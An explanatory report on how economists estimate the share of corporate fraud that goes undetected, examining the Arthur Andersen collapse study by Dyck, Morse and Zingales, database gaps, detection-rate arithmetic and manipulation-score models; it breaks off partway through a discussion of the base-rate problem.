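# Returns to corporate fraud and the share that goes undetected

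## What counts as corporate fraud, detection and return

Corporate fraud occurs when a company or the people running it deceive outsiders for gain. In the typical case researchers study, a listed company publishes false accounts that record sales it has not made or hide a loss, and investors pay too much for its shares. Economists want to know how many companies commit fraud, how often they get caught, what the fraud costs and whether it pays. Most of the evidence concerns large American companies, which are well documented through lawsuits, regulatory notices and corrected accounts.

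Records of corporate fraud are incomplete because "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught," as the University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales told Ivanova (2023) in *Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes may just be the tip*. Recorded fraud could jump because of more cheating or better policing, and it is impossible to tell which from the records alone. Any figure for total fraud is therefore an inference that depends heavily on how the researcher defines fraud.

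### Misrepresentation, materiality and intent

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) start from the three elements that American legal practice requires for fraud. There must be a misrepresentation, meaning a false statement or an omission that makes the rest of what the company said misleading. The misrepresentation must be material, meaning important enough to matter to an investor. Finally, somebody must have intended it.

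Researchers can rarely measure intent, because only a court can establish it and these cases hardly ever reach a verdict. Dyck and colleagues attribute the lack of verdicts to directors' and officers' insurance, which does not pay for executives whom a court convicts and so gives executives a strong reason to settle. Settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, do not establish intent either, because the firms and managers in these data typically neither admitted nor denied guilt.

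Shareholder suits occasionally reach a jury verdict. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) lists three verdicts in the first half of 2026, the first since 2024. Shareholders filed 121 new suits in the same six months. The plaintiffs won one of the three cases, against Elon Musk over his statements about fake accounts on Twitter. More verdicts would not fully settle what counts as fraud, because judges disagree about intent. *Financial reporting fraud and other forms of misconduct*, a review of research in law, accounting and finance, notes that recklessness can satisfy the courts' test of intent, but that judges define recklessness differently. Most ask whether the defendant knew, or must have known, of the danger of misleading investors, while some ask how far the defendant strayed from reasonable conduct.

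Researchers measure *alleged fraud*: misconduct that led to a settled lawsuit, an enforcement action or a correction of the accounts, usually without any court finding of intent. Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, has objected that this includes honest mistakes and differences of opinion about accounting. His objection is serious for corrected accounts. It is less serious for lawsuits that survived a motion to dismiss and settled for millions, though companies sometimes pay to end a weak case.

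### Three kinds of record

A *restatement* is a company's published correction of accounts it had issued. An *SEC enforcement release* (Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release, or AAER) is a notice that the regulator has taken action over accounting or auditing misconduct. A *securities class action* is a lawsuit by shareholders who claim that false or missing information misled them.

Dyck and colleagues used all three for American companies with more than $750 million in assets, over a full business cycle from 1998 to 2005. The shares below are averages for misconduct that was under way at the time and later came to light. The last column is the years of misconduct divided by the number of cases.

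| Record | Share of companies | Cases | Years of misconduct | Years per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements, without clerical errors | 13.5% | 676 | 1,905 | 2.8 |
| Securities class actions | 3.4% | 241 | 464 | 1.9 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 2.6% | 122 | 369 | 3.0 |

The figure in the top row is five times the one in the bottom row, even before including undetected fraud. Restatements are common because companies misapply accounting rules for many reasons, and Dyck and colleagues do not call restatements fraud even after removing clerical errors.

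SEC releases have the opposite problem. The cases are serious, but they leave out some frauds because the agency lacks the budget to pursue every one. From 2001 to 2014 it issued an average of 54 releases a year, compared with 220 class actions. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that factors other than merit also influence which cases attract attention, including a company's distance from an SEC office and the career concerns of SEC lawyers.

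Law firms that bring class actions look for a large fall in the share price and a defendant able to pay, so small companies rarely face a suit. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, the chance of a suit was about 0.5% for smaller companies and 2% for large ones. Many of the suits filed also fail. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) reports that of 105 federal cases resolved in the first half of 2026, 65 were dismissed and 40 settled. Dyck and colleagues drop the dismissed suits and those that settled for less than $3 million, which is sensible but means waiting for suits to be resolved. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) puts the median time to settlement at 3.3 years, so a researcher working today cannot yet sort last year's filings into strong and weak.

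A narrower definition of fraud lowers the count again. Shareholders filed 207 class actions in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research. *Accounting-related class actions plunge to record low* (Accounting Today, 2026) reports that only 34 of that year's suits concerned accounting.

The choice of database can change a study's results. Karpoff (2017), in *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research*, describes a test that he ran with three co-authors. They assembled full histories of 1,243 cases in which regulators had penalised a company for financial misrepresentation, and compared them with four popular databases (two of restatements, one of class actions, one of SEC releases). Each database lacked between 13% and 61% of the events it was meant to contain. When the team repeated tests of how companies change around the discovery of misconduct with a different database, only 39%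 of the results replicated.

The same comparison gives some support to Grundfest. Depending on the database, between 2.6% and 42.6% of the events were linked to fraud charges brought by regulators. But regulators miss some frauds, so the share of events that involved fraud could be higher. The SEC, for example, received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment firm and failed to act on them.

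Lawsuits and SEC releases also lag the discovery of fraud. Computer Associates, a software company, misreported more than $500 million of revenue between 1998 and 2000. The New York Times exposed the practice on 29 April 2001. According to Karpoff and colleagues, the class action in the standard database followed 302 days later and the first SEC release 998 days later. A study that dated the discovery by the SEC release would count the fraud as concealed for almost three years after investors knew about it.

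### Two hard cases: Sotheby's and backdated options

The auction house Sotheby's fixed prices with its rival Christie's. After the Department of Justice indicted the company, shareholders sued it for failing to disclose that much of its revenue came from prices the two houses could not sustain. The accounts contained no error, so a count of restatements would exclude the case. It still meets the legal definition of securities fraud, because the company omitted a material fact, and it is recorded as such in class-action data.

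The Sotheby's case is not unusual. In an earlier data set that Dyck and colleagues draw on, 35% of the securities frauds were failures to disclose some other breach of the law. Including such cases is fine when measuring how often companies mislead investors, but it causes problems when estimating how much companies gain from fraud. Sotheby's made its extra money from its customers through price-fixing, and its silence towards shareholders only protected that gain.

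Stock options present the opposite problem, because conduct can meet the definition of fraud without appearing in any record. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a set price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose the shares trade at $50 today and traded at $40 three weeks ago. If the company backdates the grant to the earlier day, the executive is immediately $10 a share better off, and the gain is hidden from anyone reading the accounts. Outsiders did not understand that companies were doing this until the economist Erik Lie published a paper in 2005, and before then a company that did it ran very little risk.

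Bebchuk and colleagues later examined option grants from 1996 to 2005 and estimated that 12% of listed companies had "lucky" chief executives or directors, meaning ones who received options on the day of the month with the lowest share price. Some of these dates could have been chance, so the pattern is better evidence about companies in general than about any one company. It is still a rare look at how people behaved when they had little reason to fear discovery. Detection then became more likely because one academic had worked out where to look, even though the grants themselves were the same, so a detection rate applies only to a particular type of fraud in a particular period.

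### From caught fraud to all fraud

Write F for "this company is committing fraud". Researchers can observe Pr(F, caught), the share of companies that both commit fraud and end up in the records. They want Pr(F), the share committing fraud whether or not anyone finds out. What connects the two is the *detection likelihood*, Pr(caught | F), which is the probability that a fraud which exists comes to light. The share in the records is the share committing fraud multiplied by the detection likelihood, so

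Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) / Pr(caught | F).

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 companies, the records eventually show that 30, or 3%, were committing fraud this year. If half of all frauds come to light, the true number is 60 companies, or 6%. If only a quarter do, it is 120 companies, or 12%, and 90 of them were never caught. The detection rate can't be worked out from the 30 known cases, so it has to be estimated from evidence outside the records. Dyck and colleagues get their best estimate of that rate, about one third, from the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen.

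Total fraud is estimated by dividing detected fraud by the likelihood of detection, so overestimating that likelihood makes the total too low. Errors in the numerator matter too. If 6 of the 30 companies had settled groundless suits just to end them, the estimate would fall from 12% to 9.6%. The numerator and denominator must also cover the same kind of misconduct. The likelihood of detecting false accounts is a poor guide to the likelihood of detecting secret price-fixing, since a new auditor who would spot false accounts has little chance of spotting price-fixing.

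### Rates that depend on time

*Prevalence* is the share of companies engaged in fraud in a given year. The *initiation rate* is the share that begin a new fraud that year. Prevalence is higher because most frauds last more than a year. If conditions are fairly steady, prevalence roughly equals the initiation rate times the average length of a fraud in years.

For frauds that came to light, dividing the prevalence in the table above by the average length gives the share of large companies that started a fraud each year. Class actions show a prevalence of 3.4% and an average length of 1.9 years, which gives about 1.8% a year. For SEC releases, 2.6% divided by 3.0 years gives about 0.9%. The class-action rate is double the SEC rate, even though prevalence is fairly close, because the cases the SEC pursued had gone on for longer. The same calculation for undetected fraud requires guessing how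 long it lasts, which may well be longer because nobody interrupts it.

Detection can also be measured in different ways. The detection likelihood covers the whole life of a fraud and any later period when someone might still uncover it. The *annual detection rate* is the probability that an ongoing fraud comes to light within one year. If that rate is q in every year, a fraud that runs for n years has a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of being discovered while it is running. At 15% a year for three years, that chance is 39%. So one author could report that 15% of frauds are caught and another could report 39% for the same companies.

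### Loss to shareholders, gain to the firm, gain to managers

People who ask what fraud is worth often run together three sums that can differ in size and even in sign.

The *loss to shareholders* is the easiest to see, because the share price falls when the fraud is revealed. Part of that fall only removes the earlier inflation in the price, which shareholders who sold before then have already collected. The *gain to the firm* is any benefit the deception brings to the business, such as cheaper capital when it sells new shares or borrows on the strength of false accounts. The *gain to managers* consists of the bonuses, profits on their own shares and continued employment that those responsible get from the fraud. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, measure only this last gain, comparing top managers' benefits with their losses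 from discovery.

An executive can gain from fraud even when it costs her company far more. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of her company. Overstating its profits will bring her $5 million and cost the company $100 million on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. She bears $1 million of that cost through her shares, so she comes out $4 million ahead, leaving aside any personal punishment. An owner with 100% of the shares would bear the whole $100 million and presumably wouldn't commit the fraud. Dyck and colleagues treat fraud as a cost of dispersed ownership for this reason.

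The *private return* to fraud is the expected gain to whoever commits it, minus the expected cost of being caught. It equals G − Pr(caught | F) × C, where G is the gain and C is the cost of being caught. The firm and its managers have different private returns because their gains and costs differ. An honest competitor, whether run by people or AI systems, gives up the firm's private return by not cheating, while a dishonest rival can spend that money on lower prices or expansion. The managers' private return affects how many dishonest rivals there are, because managers can profit from a fraud that loses money for their company.

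This report covers fraud by a company. In fraud against a company, such as theft by an employee or a false invoice from a supplier, the company is the victim and has a strong reason to look for the culprit. When the company itself is deceiving investors, the insiders best placed to notice may be the ones who profit. Madoff's firm had both kinds. It paid employees lavishly to keep quiet about the deception of its clients, and, as Dyck and colleagues recount, some of them also stole from it. Options backdating has features of both. The company published false accounts, which makes it fraud by the company, but the money went from its shareholders to its executives.

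## The collapse of Arthur Andersen as a test of how much fraud is caught

To estimate how likely fraud is to be detected, researchers need a situation in which nearly all of it comes to light. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big American audit firms, to approximate one. About a fifth of large listed companies used Andersen in 2001. After the collapse, these clients had to open their books to a new auditor, while investors and journalists watched for another scandal. If fraud then surfaced more often at these companies than at others, researchers can use the gap to roughly estimate how much was still hidden at the others.

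### Why Andersen's former clients came under suspicion

Andersen's trouble began with Enron, a Houston energy company that it audited. On 22 October 2001 Enron acknowledged an SEC inquiry into possible conflicts of interest in its partnerships, and it soon collapsed in an accounting scandal. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey 2003) recounts how Andersen destroyed documents about Enron, plea talks with the Justice Department broke down, and prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002 on one count of obstruction of justice. The firm was convicted in June.

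A new auditor has a reason to correct an old misstatement quickly. If it reports the problem, the blame falls on its predecessor, but if it signs the accounts and the problem emerges later, shareholders may sue the new auditor too. Audit firms seem to have taken this risk seriously with Andersen's clients, since Kealey and colleagues found that the longer Andersen had audited a company, the more its next auditor charged.

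Others were also looking for fraud at Andersen's clients. The clients' share prices fell when Andersen's problems became public, which suggests that investors had begun to doubt the accounts it had signed. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had an obvious reason to search these companies for fraud like Enron's.

Dyck and colleagues date the extra scrutiny from 30 November 2001. They count only frauds that began before that date and came to light between then and the end of 2003. This avoids the problem of deterrence, because the people committing these frauds had started without knowing that Andersen was about to collapse. A law forcing companies to change auditors every few years would make a worse experiment, since managers would see the change coming and might cheat less.

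### Turning two observed rates into a detection likelihood

Write A for a former Andersen client and N for any other company. As before, the share of companies caught is the share committing fraud times the detection likelihood. Applying that to each group and dividing one by the other gives

Pr(F, caught | N) / Pr(F, caught | A) = [Pr(F | N) × Pr(caught | F, N)] / [Pr(F | A) × Pr(caught | F, A)].

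Everything on the left is observable and nothing on the right is. Dyck and colleagues get around this with two assumptions:

- **Equal fraud beforehand.** Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to be committing fraud, so Pr(F | A) = Pr(F | N) and the two terms cancel.
- **Full exposure afterwards.** All the fraud at former Andersen clients came to light, so Pr(caught | F, A) = 1.

Only Pr(caught | F, N) remains on the right. This is the likelihood of detecting fraud at companies under ordinary scrutiny, and it equals the rate at which fraud surfaced at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. Both rates cover the same months, so a boom or recession that changes the amount of fraud everywhere does not affect the ratio.

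The assumptions are strong, and it helps to see what happens when they fail. Let R be the observed ratio, r the amount of fraud at Andersen's clients relative to other companies, and s the share of their fraud that came to light. Then

detection likelihood = R × r × s.

On its own, R understates the share of fraud that is detected if Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than average (r above 1), and overstates it if some of their fraud stayed hidden (s below 1). Most objections to the study are about r or s.

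### What the counts show

The main sample has 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. Dyck and colleagues add a narrower measure to the usual three records, one that suits this experiment especially well. It covers class actions over frauds that an auditor exposed by resigning or by refusing to give the accounts a clean opinion.

They publish the total number of cases and the ratio for each measure. The split between the two groups in this table was calculated from those figures.

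| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed by auditors | about 7 (2.0%) | about 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, without clerical errors | about 51 (14.4%) | about 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | about 15 (4.2%) | about 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | about 13 (3.7%) | about 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

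In the top row, auditors exposed fraud at 7 of 353 former Andersen clients (1.98%) and at 14 of 2,404 other companies (0.58%). The second rate is 0.29 times the first. If fraud had surfaced at the other companies as often as it did at Andersen's former clients, there would have been about 48 cases instead of 14. Under the two assumptions, the additional 34 were real frauds that nobody found.

All four ratios are below 1, as one would expect if scrutiny uncovered fraud that normally stays hidden. The evidence is strongest for restatements and weakest for SEC releases, where the difference from 1 is significant only at the 7% level.

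Dyck and colleagues prefer the two lower ratios because auditors can catch false accounts, which makes the assumption of full exposure most believable for those measures. By contrast, class actions over undisclosed price-fixing would not rise much at former Andersen clients even if many of them were fixing prices, and the SEC had little to gain from pursuing cases connected to a defunct audit firm. Pooling auditor-exposed frauds with restatements gives the paper's best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Pooling all four measures gives 0.38.

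Restatements make up 168 of the 189 cases in the pooled figure, so the headline claim that a third of frauds get caught is almost entirely about restatements, which Dyck and colleagues themselves decline to call fraud. The other 21 cases are consistent with that claim, but they are too few to be strong evidence on their own.

### From one third caught to 10% of companies

The study then divides the share of companies in each record by the detection likelihood. It leaves former Andersen clients out of that share because their fraud was unusually likely to surface. The results depend on whether one uses each measure's own ratio or the pooled 0.33.

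| Measure | Caught, average year | Total, using its own ratio | Total, using 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed by auditors | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| SEC enforcement releases | 2.6% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Securities class actions | 3.4% | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Restatements, without clerical errors | 13.5% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The well-known 10% figure comes from the class-action row of the table, using the pooled ratio. Dyck and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 7% to 14% and use it to estimate that fraud costs 1.6% of equity value a year. The 41% figure for accounting violations is much less alarming than it looks because it includes plenty of inconsequential misreporting. Dyck and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of companies that seriously misreport.

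For the reason about price-fixing given above, 0.47 is plausibly too high for class actions. But replacing it with 0.33 assumes that the frauds behind class actions stay hidden as often as misapplied accounting rules do. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Price-fixing may be harder to spot than a false account because the conspirators keep it out of the books, but a fraud big enough to crash the share price may be harder to conceal than dubious accounting for leases.

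In their August 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues explicitly made a version of this assumption, that frauds outside the accounts are no easier to detect than frauds inside them. They had no data to test it but thought it cautious, since anyone can compare a company's accounts with its past results and its competitors' figures. They also tried the opposite extreme, assuming that every fraud outside the accounts is detected. That raised their main estimate of the detection likelihood from 0.27 to 0.53, and the lowest prevalence they could get was 5.5%.

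The published interval of 7% to 14% does not include this uncertainty, because it only allows for chance variation in the pooled ratio. A rough interval for the class-action ratio, calculated from the counts above, would put prevalence between 4% and 13%. "Between 7% and 10%" is a fairer summary of the study than "10%".

Both figures are also averages over good and bad years. With the pooled ratio, prevalence was 14.6% in 2000–2001, at the end of the dot-com boom, and 7.0% in 2004–2005.

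### Were Andersen's clients worse to begin with?

Most readers will first doubt the assumption that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies. Andersen audited Enron and destroyed Enron documents, so it may have been a lax auditor that attracted dishonest companies. Dyck and colleagues reply that Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and that the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. This doesn't prove much, since an auditor can be lax without committing a crime.

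The better reply uses data from 1998 to 2000, before the collapse. In those years, 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of other companies had a fraud that an auditor caught. The figures were 3.5% and 4.6% for SEC releases, and 7.0% and 8.5% for class actions. Only restatements were more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4% against 13.7%, and chance could easily explain that gap.

But counts of caught fraud could look normal even if Andersen's clients cheated more, because Andersen may also have caught them less. So Dyck and colleagues also compare scores that predict manipulation from the accounts themselves and do not depend on anyone being caught. The scores use warning signs such as unpaid customer bills growing faster than sales. On one score, 32% of Andersen's clients were above the danger threshold, compared with 41% of other companies. Most of that difference disappears after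 adjusting for the industries Andersen served. None of the tests shows Andersen's clients to be significantly worse.

Andersen's clients would have needed three times as much fraud as other companies to explain the whole result without any hidden fraud. No difference in the earlier data comes close to that. A smaller difference could still matter. If the 20% excess of restatements among Andersen's clients was real, the detection likelihood for restatements would rise from 0.34 to 0.40.

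Andersen's Houston office is a special case. Krishnan and Visvanathan found that its clients managed their earnings more than local clients of the other big firms did. But Dyck and colleagues matched Andersen's Texas clients with similar Texas companies and found no difference in fraud. Leaving Texas out barely changes the results.

### Few cases and one awkward industry

The ratio of 0.29 depends on a count of only seven frauds that auditors exposed at former Andersen clients. If they had exposed five instead of seven, the ratio would have been 0.41. On this measure alone, a rough 95% interval from the counts puts the share of frauds caught between 0.12 and 0.73.

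Andersen's mix of clients also differed from the comparison group's. Communication and transport companies made up 16% of Andersen's clients, against 10% of the comparison group. Andersen had twice the share of utilities and less than half the share of computer companies. Dyck and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis leaving out one industry at a time, and describe the results as substantially unchanged.

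That is too generous for auditor-exposed fraud. Excluding communication and transport doubles the ratio to 0.59, which is no longer statistically different from 1. The published figures imply that about four of Andersen's seven cases were in that industry, leaving about three to compare with 13 others. Perhaps telecommunications companies committed a lot of fraud just before the collapse, or the four cases were there by chance.

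The ratio for restatements stays between 0.31 and 0.37 whichever industry Dyck and colleagues remove, and between 0.30 and 0.40 when they remove regions or large states instead. Restatements therefore provide fairly secure evidence that extra scrutiny uncovers a lot of extra misreporting. The evidence from auditor-exposed fraud, which is closer to what most people mean by fraud, is much less secure.

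### Did scrutiny only bring discovery forward?

The ratio used to measure detection likelihood could be low even if every fraud eventually comes to light, because it counts only cases found by the end of 2003. New auditors at Andersen's former clients might find frauds within two years, while similar frauds at other companies take five. The ratio would then measure the chance of discovery within about 25 months.

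A 33% chance of detection over 25 months is equivalent to an annual rate of about 18%. If discovery continued at that rate for five years, 62% of frauds would come to light, and the estimated prevalence of fraud would fall from 10% to about 5.5%. This illustration stops at five years because, since 2002, shareholders have had at most five years from a violation to bring a class action.

Dyck and colleagues answer with a placebo test, repeating the comparison for the same companies in 2004 to 2006, when the unusual scrutiny had faded and the comparison should show no difference. If the scrutiny had only brought discoveries forward, former Andersen clients should have had fewer in this later period, making the ratio higher than 1. The ratios were 0.98 for SEC releases, 1.12 for restatements and 0.63 for class actions, and none was statistically different from 1.

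This is some evidence against the objection, but its strength depends on when the frauds revealed in 2004 to 2006 began. New frauds would be little evidence of whether the old ones would have come out anyway, while old frauds would mean that exposure at former Andersen clients had not been complete.

The class-action figure of 0.63 is also a problem. Taken at face value, it means that former Andersen clients were still caught more often than other companies after the extra scrutiny ended, as would be expected if they had always been more prone to fraud or to lawsuits. Correcting for this would raise the detection likelihood for class actions from 0.47 to about 0.74. Chance would produce a gap this big about a quarter of the time, so the correction may be unwarranted, but the test is too weak to rule out a real difference.

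The 2014 draft allows another rough check because it used a longer window, from 2002 to 2006. If other companies' frauds were merely slower to surface, a longer window should give a higher ratio. The draft's ratio was slightly higher than the published version's for SEC releases (0.57 compared with 0.52) and slightly lower for auditor-exposed frauds (0.27 compared with 0.29). The comparison is weak evidence, because the samples differ in other ways and the draft's collection of lawsuits stopped in 2004, but it gives no sign that most of the missing frauds had surfaced by 2006.

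Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, independently confirm that discovery got faster. They matched former Andersen clients whose misstatements began in 2000 or 2001 with companies that started misstating in the same quarter but kept their auditor. The former Andersen clients' misstatements ended significantly sooner, which supports the idea that a new auditor looks harder. The sample contains only companies that eventually restated, so it can't be used to determine whether the slower cases would have stayed hidden for ever.

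The Andersen experiment also covers only frauds that were still hidden in November 2001. Clumsy frauds that began in 1999 and collapsed in 2000 are left out, so the remaining ones were probably harder to catch than the average fraud. If so, the chance that a newly started fraud is ever caught is higher than the estimated third.

### Is one third really an upper bound?

Dyck and colleagues present their estimate as an upper bound on detection, and so a lower bound on total fraud, because no amount of scrutiny finds everything. If new auditors and others exposed only 80% of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the true detection likelihood would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.27, and prevalence would be nearly 13% instead of 10%.

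Exposure was probably incomplete. By one estimate, at a quarter of Andersen's clients the partner in charge of the audit moved to another firm and brought the client with him. These partners probably did not want to reveal their own past mistakes. Their new firms would still have checked their work, and the chief executive of Grant Thornton, one of the firms that took on such clients, testified that other people there had reviewed the engagement. Even if these partners had hidden everything, exposure would have been 75% and the detection likelihood about 0.25.

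The comparison group also came under more scrutiny after Enron, and again after the accounting scandal at the telecommunications company WorldCom in 2002. In ordinary times a smaller share of its fraud would have come to light, which also suggests that one third is on the high side.

But the argument for an upper bound accounts only for incomplete exposure. It assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to misconduct than other companies, that the extra discoveries would not have happened later anyway, and that what the new auditors found was really misconduct.

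A nervous new auditor may insist on restating a judgement that another auditor would reasonably have accepted. The 2014 draft notes that auditors of former Andersen clients were unusually conservative and treats this as a sign that they were correcting earlier misstatements, but it could equally be a sign that they were too cautious. If 10 of the 51 restatements resulted from excess caution, the ratio for restatements would be 0.42 instead of 0.34. Lawyers might also have brought more suits against companies because of their association with Andersen, although excluding dismissed suits and small settlements should remove many of the weak ones.

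One third is therefore better treated as a central estimate than as an upper bound, because some errors make it too high, others make it too low, and there is no good way to tell which are larger.

### Smaller companies

If the result reflects hidden misconduct and not some quirk of large companies, it should also appear among smaller ones. An earlier study by Krishnan and colleagues gave reason to doubt that it does. They looked at how often the remaining big audit firms warned that a client might not survive the coming year. Among large companies, 5.6% of former Andersen clients received such a warning, compared with 2.3% of others. Among small companies, former Andersen clients received fewer warnings than others, at 6.2% compared with 14.5%.

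Dyck and colleagues suspected that the big firms had accepted only the healthiest of Andersen's small clients and left the rest to less prestigious auditors. So they repeated their test on 772 small former Andersen clients and 6,781 other small companies, regardless of who audited them afterwards. The detection likelihood was 0.42 for restatements, 0.29 for class actions and 0.64 for SEC releases, though the SEC figure was not statistically different from 1.

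The low class-action figure partly reflects lawyers' reluctance to sue small companies. The published ratio implies that about 1.7% of small former Andersen clients faced a qualifying suit, much closer to the 2% for large companies than to the 0.5% for other small ones. The link to Andersen seems to have made small companies worth suing. A fraud at a small company that nobody sues over is undetected by this measure, even if many people know about it.

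### How the estimate changed, and whether it applies now

The estimates changed over the decade it took to publish the paper. In March 2013 Dyck and colleagues estimated that 14.5% of companies engage in fraud in any given year. In the August 2014 draft they put the share at 15%, based on 4.0% of companies being caught and a detection likelihood of 0.27. By 2021 they estimated that one third of frauds are detected and that 11% of large companies engage in fraud. The figure in the published paper is 10%.

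Most of the change came from choices about data. The 2014 draft estimated the likelihood of detection from auditor-exposed fraud alone, while the published paper adds restatements, which are far more numerous and have a slightly higher ratio. The draft also raised the caught share from 3.4% to 4.0% to allow for frauds that would surface after its data ended. The later versions are better grounded, but the estimate is sensitive to these choices, since it fell from 15% to 10% with no change in the basic idea.

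The 2014 draft included a second method, which the published paper leaves out. Dyck and colleagues estimated how often fraud would surface if six conditions that might favour discovery all held, such as heavy coverage by financial analysts and rewards for employees who report fraud. The predicted rate was 8.4%, against 1.8% otherwise, which gives a detection likelihood of 0.22 and a prevalence of 18%. Managers who know they are being watched should cheat less, which would make even 0.22 too high. But only four of the six conditions had a clear effect on detection, and a company that meets all six is unusual in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Andersen comparison.

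The data come from 1998 to 2005, mostly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 could take full effect. Congress passed the Act in response to Enron and WorldCom, and it tightened the rules on auditing and internal controls. Dyck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it reduced fraud. Singer and Zhang found that the longer a company had kept the same auditor, the longer its misstatements lasted, and that this effect weakened after the Act but did not disappear. This is slight evidence that auditing may have improved, but it does not provide an updated estimate of how likely fraud is to be detected.

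Publicity about the study has gone beyond its evidence. Dyck told CFO Brew (2023) that "[at] 10% of firms that you're looking at today, there's an ongoing fraud," although the study's most recent data were then about 17 years old. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports his guess that the ratio of undetected to detected fraud is similar in Canada. That may be true, but the experiment did not cover Canada.

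Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a detailed critique. Andersen's collapse cannot be repeated, but another team could check the results using different records of misconduct. This would be well worth doing because findings in this field often change depending on the database used.

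## Other estimates of hidden fraud and why they disagree

Andersen's collapse exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Most researchers have no such event and must rely on records of offenders who have already been caught. About 4% of companies on the two main American stock exchanges restate their earnings each year. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, points out that these could be the only companies that misstate their earnings, or every company could be misstating them and only 4% getting caught.

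To choose between these possibilities, researchers have to add an assumption from outside the records. Some assume that hidden offenders resemble known ones and search for companies with similar accounts. Others assume they know which conditions make fraud tempting and which make it easy to catch. Zakolyukina assumes that chief executives misstate earnings when they benefit from doing so. A fourth group asked finance chiefs for their opinions instead of using the records. The resulting estimates of the share of companies that misreport range from at most 15% to about 60%, partly because the studies count different things.

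### Scores that predict manipulation

Researchers can also look for hidden fraud with the manipulation scores used to compare Andersen's clients with other companies. Messod Beneish, an accounting researcher, published the best-known one in 1999. It combines eight ratios, including the growth of unpaid customer bills relative to sales. Researchers treat a company that scores above about −2.2 as a likely manipulator.

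That threshold flags far too many companies to be used for counting fraud. When Dyck and colleagues applied it to large American companies for 1998 to 2000, 58.5% of Andersen's clients and 62.4% of other companies exceeded it. A growing company that gives its customers longer to pay can exceed the threshold without doing anything wrong.

Dechow and three co-authors (2011) built a later score, the F-score, from SEC enforcement releases. A score of 1 means that a company has the average chance of facing such a release, and Dyck and colleagues treat 1.4 as the danger threshold. *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) analysed data for 2004 to 2010, in which only 0.5% of company-years led to a release. At that rate, a company on the danger threshold has a 0.7% chance of one. Its chance of committing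 fraud is presumably higher, but the score doesn't show how much higher.

Newer models use machine learning but have the same limitation. They are based on known misstatements, so they can't show how many others remain undetected. *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning* (2025), for example, presents a model that forecasts future misstatements from features such as comprehensive income and whether the company is foreign. Its forecasts could help an auditor decide which companies to inspect first.

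### From a score to 22% of companies

In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023) use a prediction model to estimate the number of hidden offenders. They use a comprehensive set of regulators' enforcement actions, which should avoid the gaps Karpoff had found in the popular databases. Their main model is a logistic regression, a standard formula that converts a company's characteristics into a probability.

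The model implies that in an average year, 22.3% of listed companies are misreporting in a way that regulators could sanction. The average violation lasts 3.1 years, so 7.2% of companies (22.3% / 3.1) start one each year. Regulators eventually sanction 3.5% of those companies.

Multiplying 22.3% by 3.5% shows that regulators sanctioned about 0.8% of companies in an average year. For every company they sanctioned, the model adds about 28 that they never sanctioned.

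The 22.3% appears to be the share of companies whose score passes a cutoff. In an ordinary logistic regression, the average predicted probability equals the share of known cases in the data, which here would be about 0.8%, so averaging could not produce 22.3%. *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Koski and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, also describes using Receiver Operating Characteristics theory, a common way of choosing a cutoff.

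The model ranks companies fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.78 on data held back from the fitting. This means it gives a randomly chosen sanctioned company a higher score than a randomly chosen one that was not sanctioned 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why a good model can flag mostly honest companies

A model can rank companies this well and still flag about 22% of them when very few are misreporting. For example, if 100 of 10,000 companies misreport, and a model flags 70% of the misreporters and 22% of the honest companies, it flags 2,248 companies, of which only 70 are misreporting.

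| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest | 2,178 | 7,722 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,248 | 7,752 | 10,000 |

The model flags 2,248 of 10,000 companies (22.5%), although only 100 (1%) misreport. Of the companies it flags, 97% are honest. Suppose regulators eventually sanction all 100 misreporters. A researcher who counted every flagged company as an offender would conclude that regulators catch about 4% of offenders, close to the published 3.5%, even though the true share is 100%.

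This is the base-rate problem. When offenders are rare, even a modest error rate among honest companies produces more false alarms than there are offenders. If s is the share of misreporters that the model flags and f is the share of honest companies that it flags, then

true share misreporting = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

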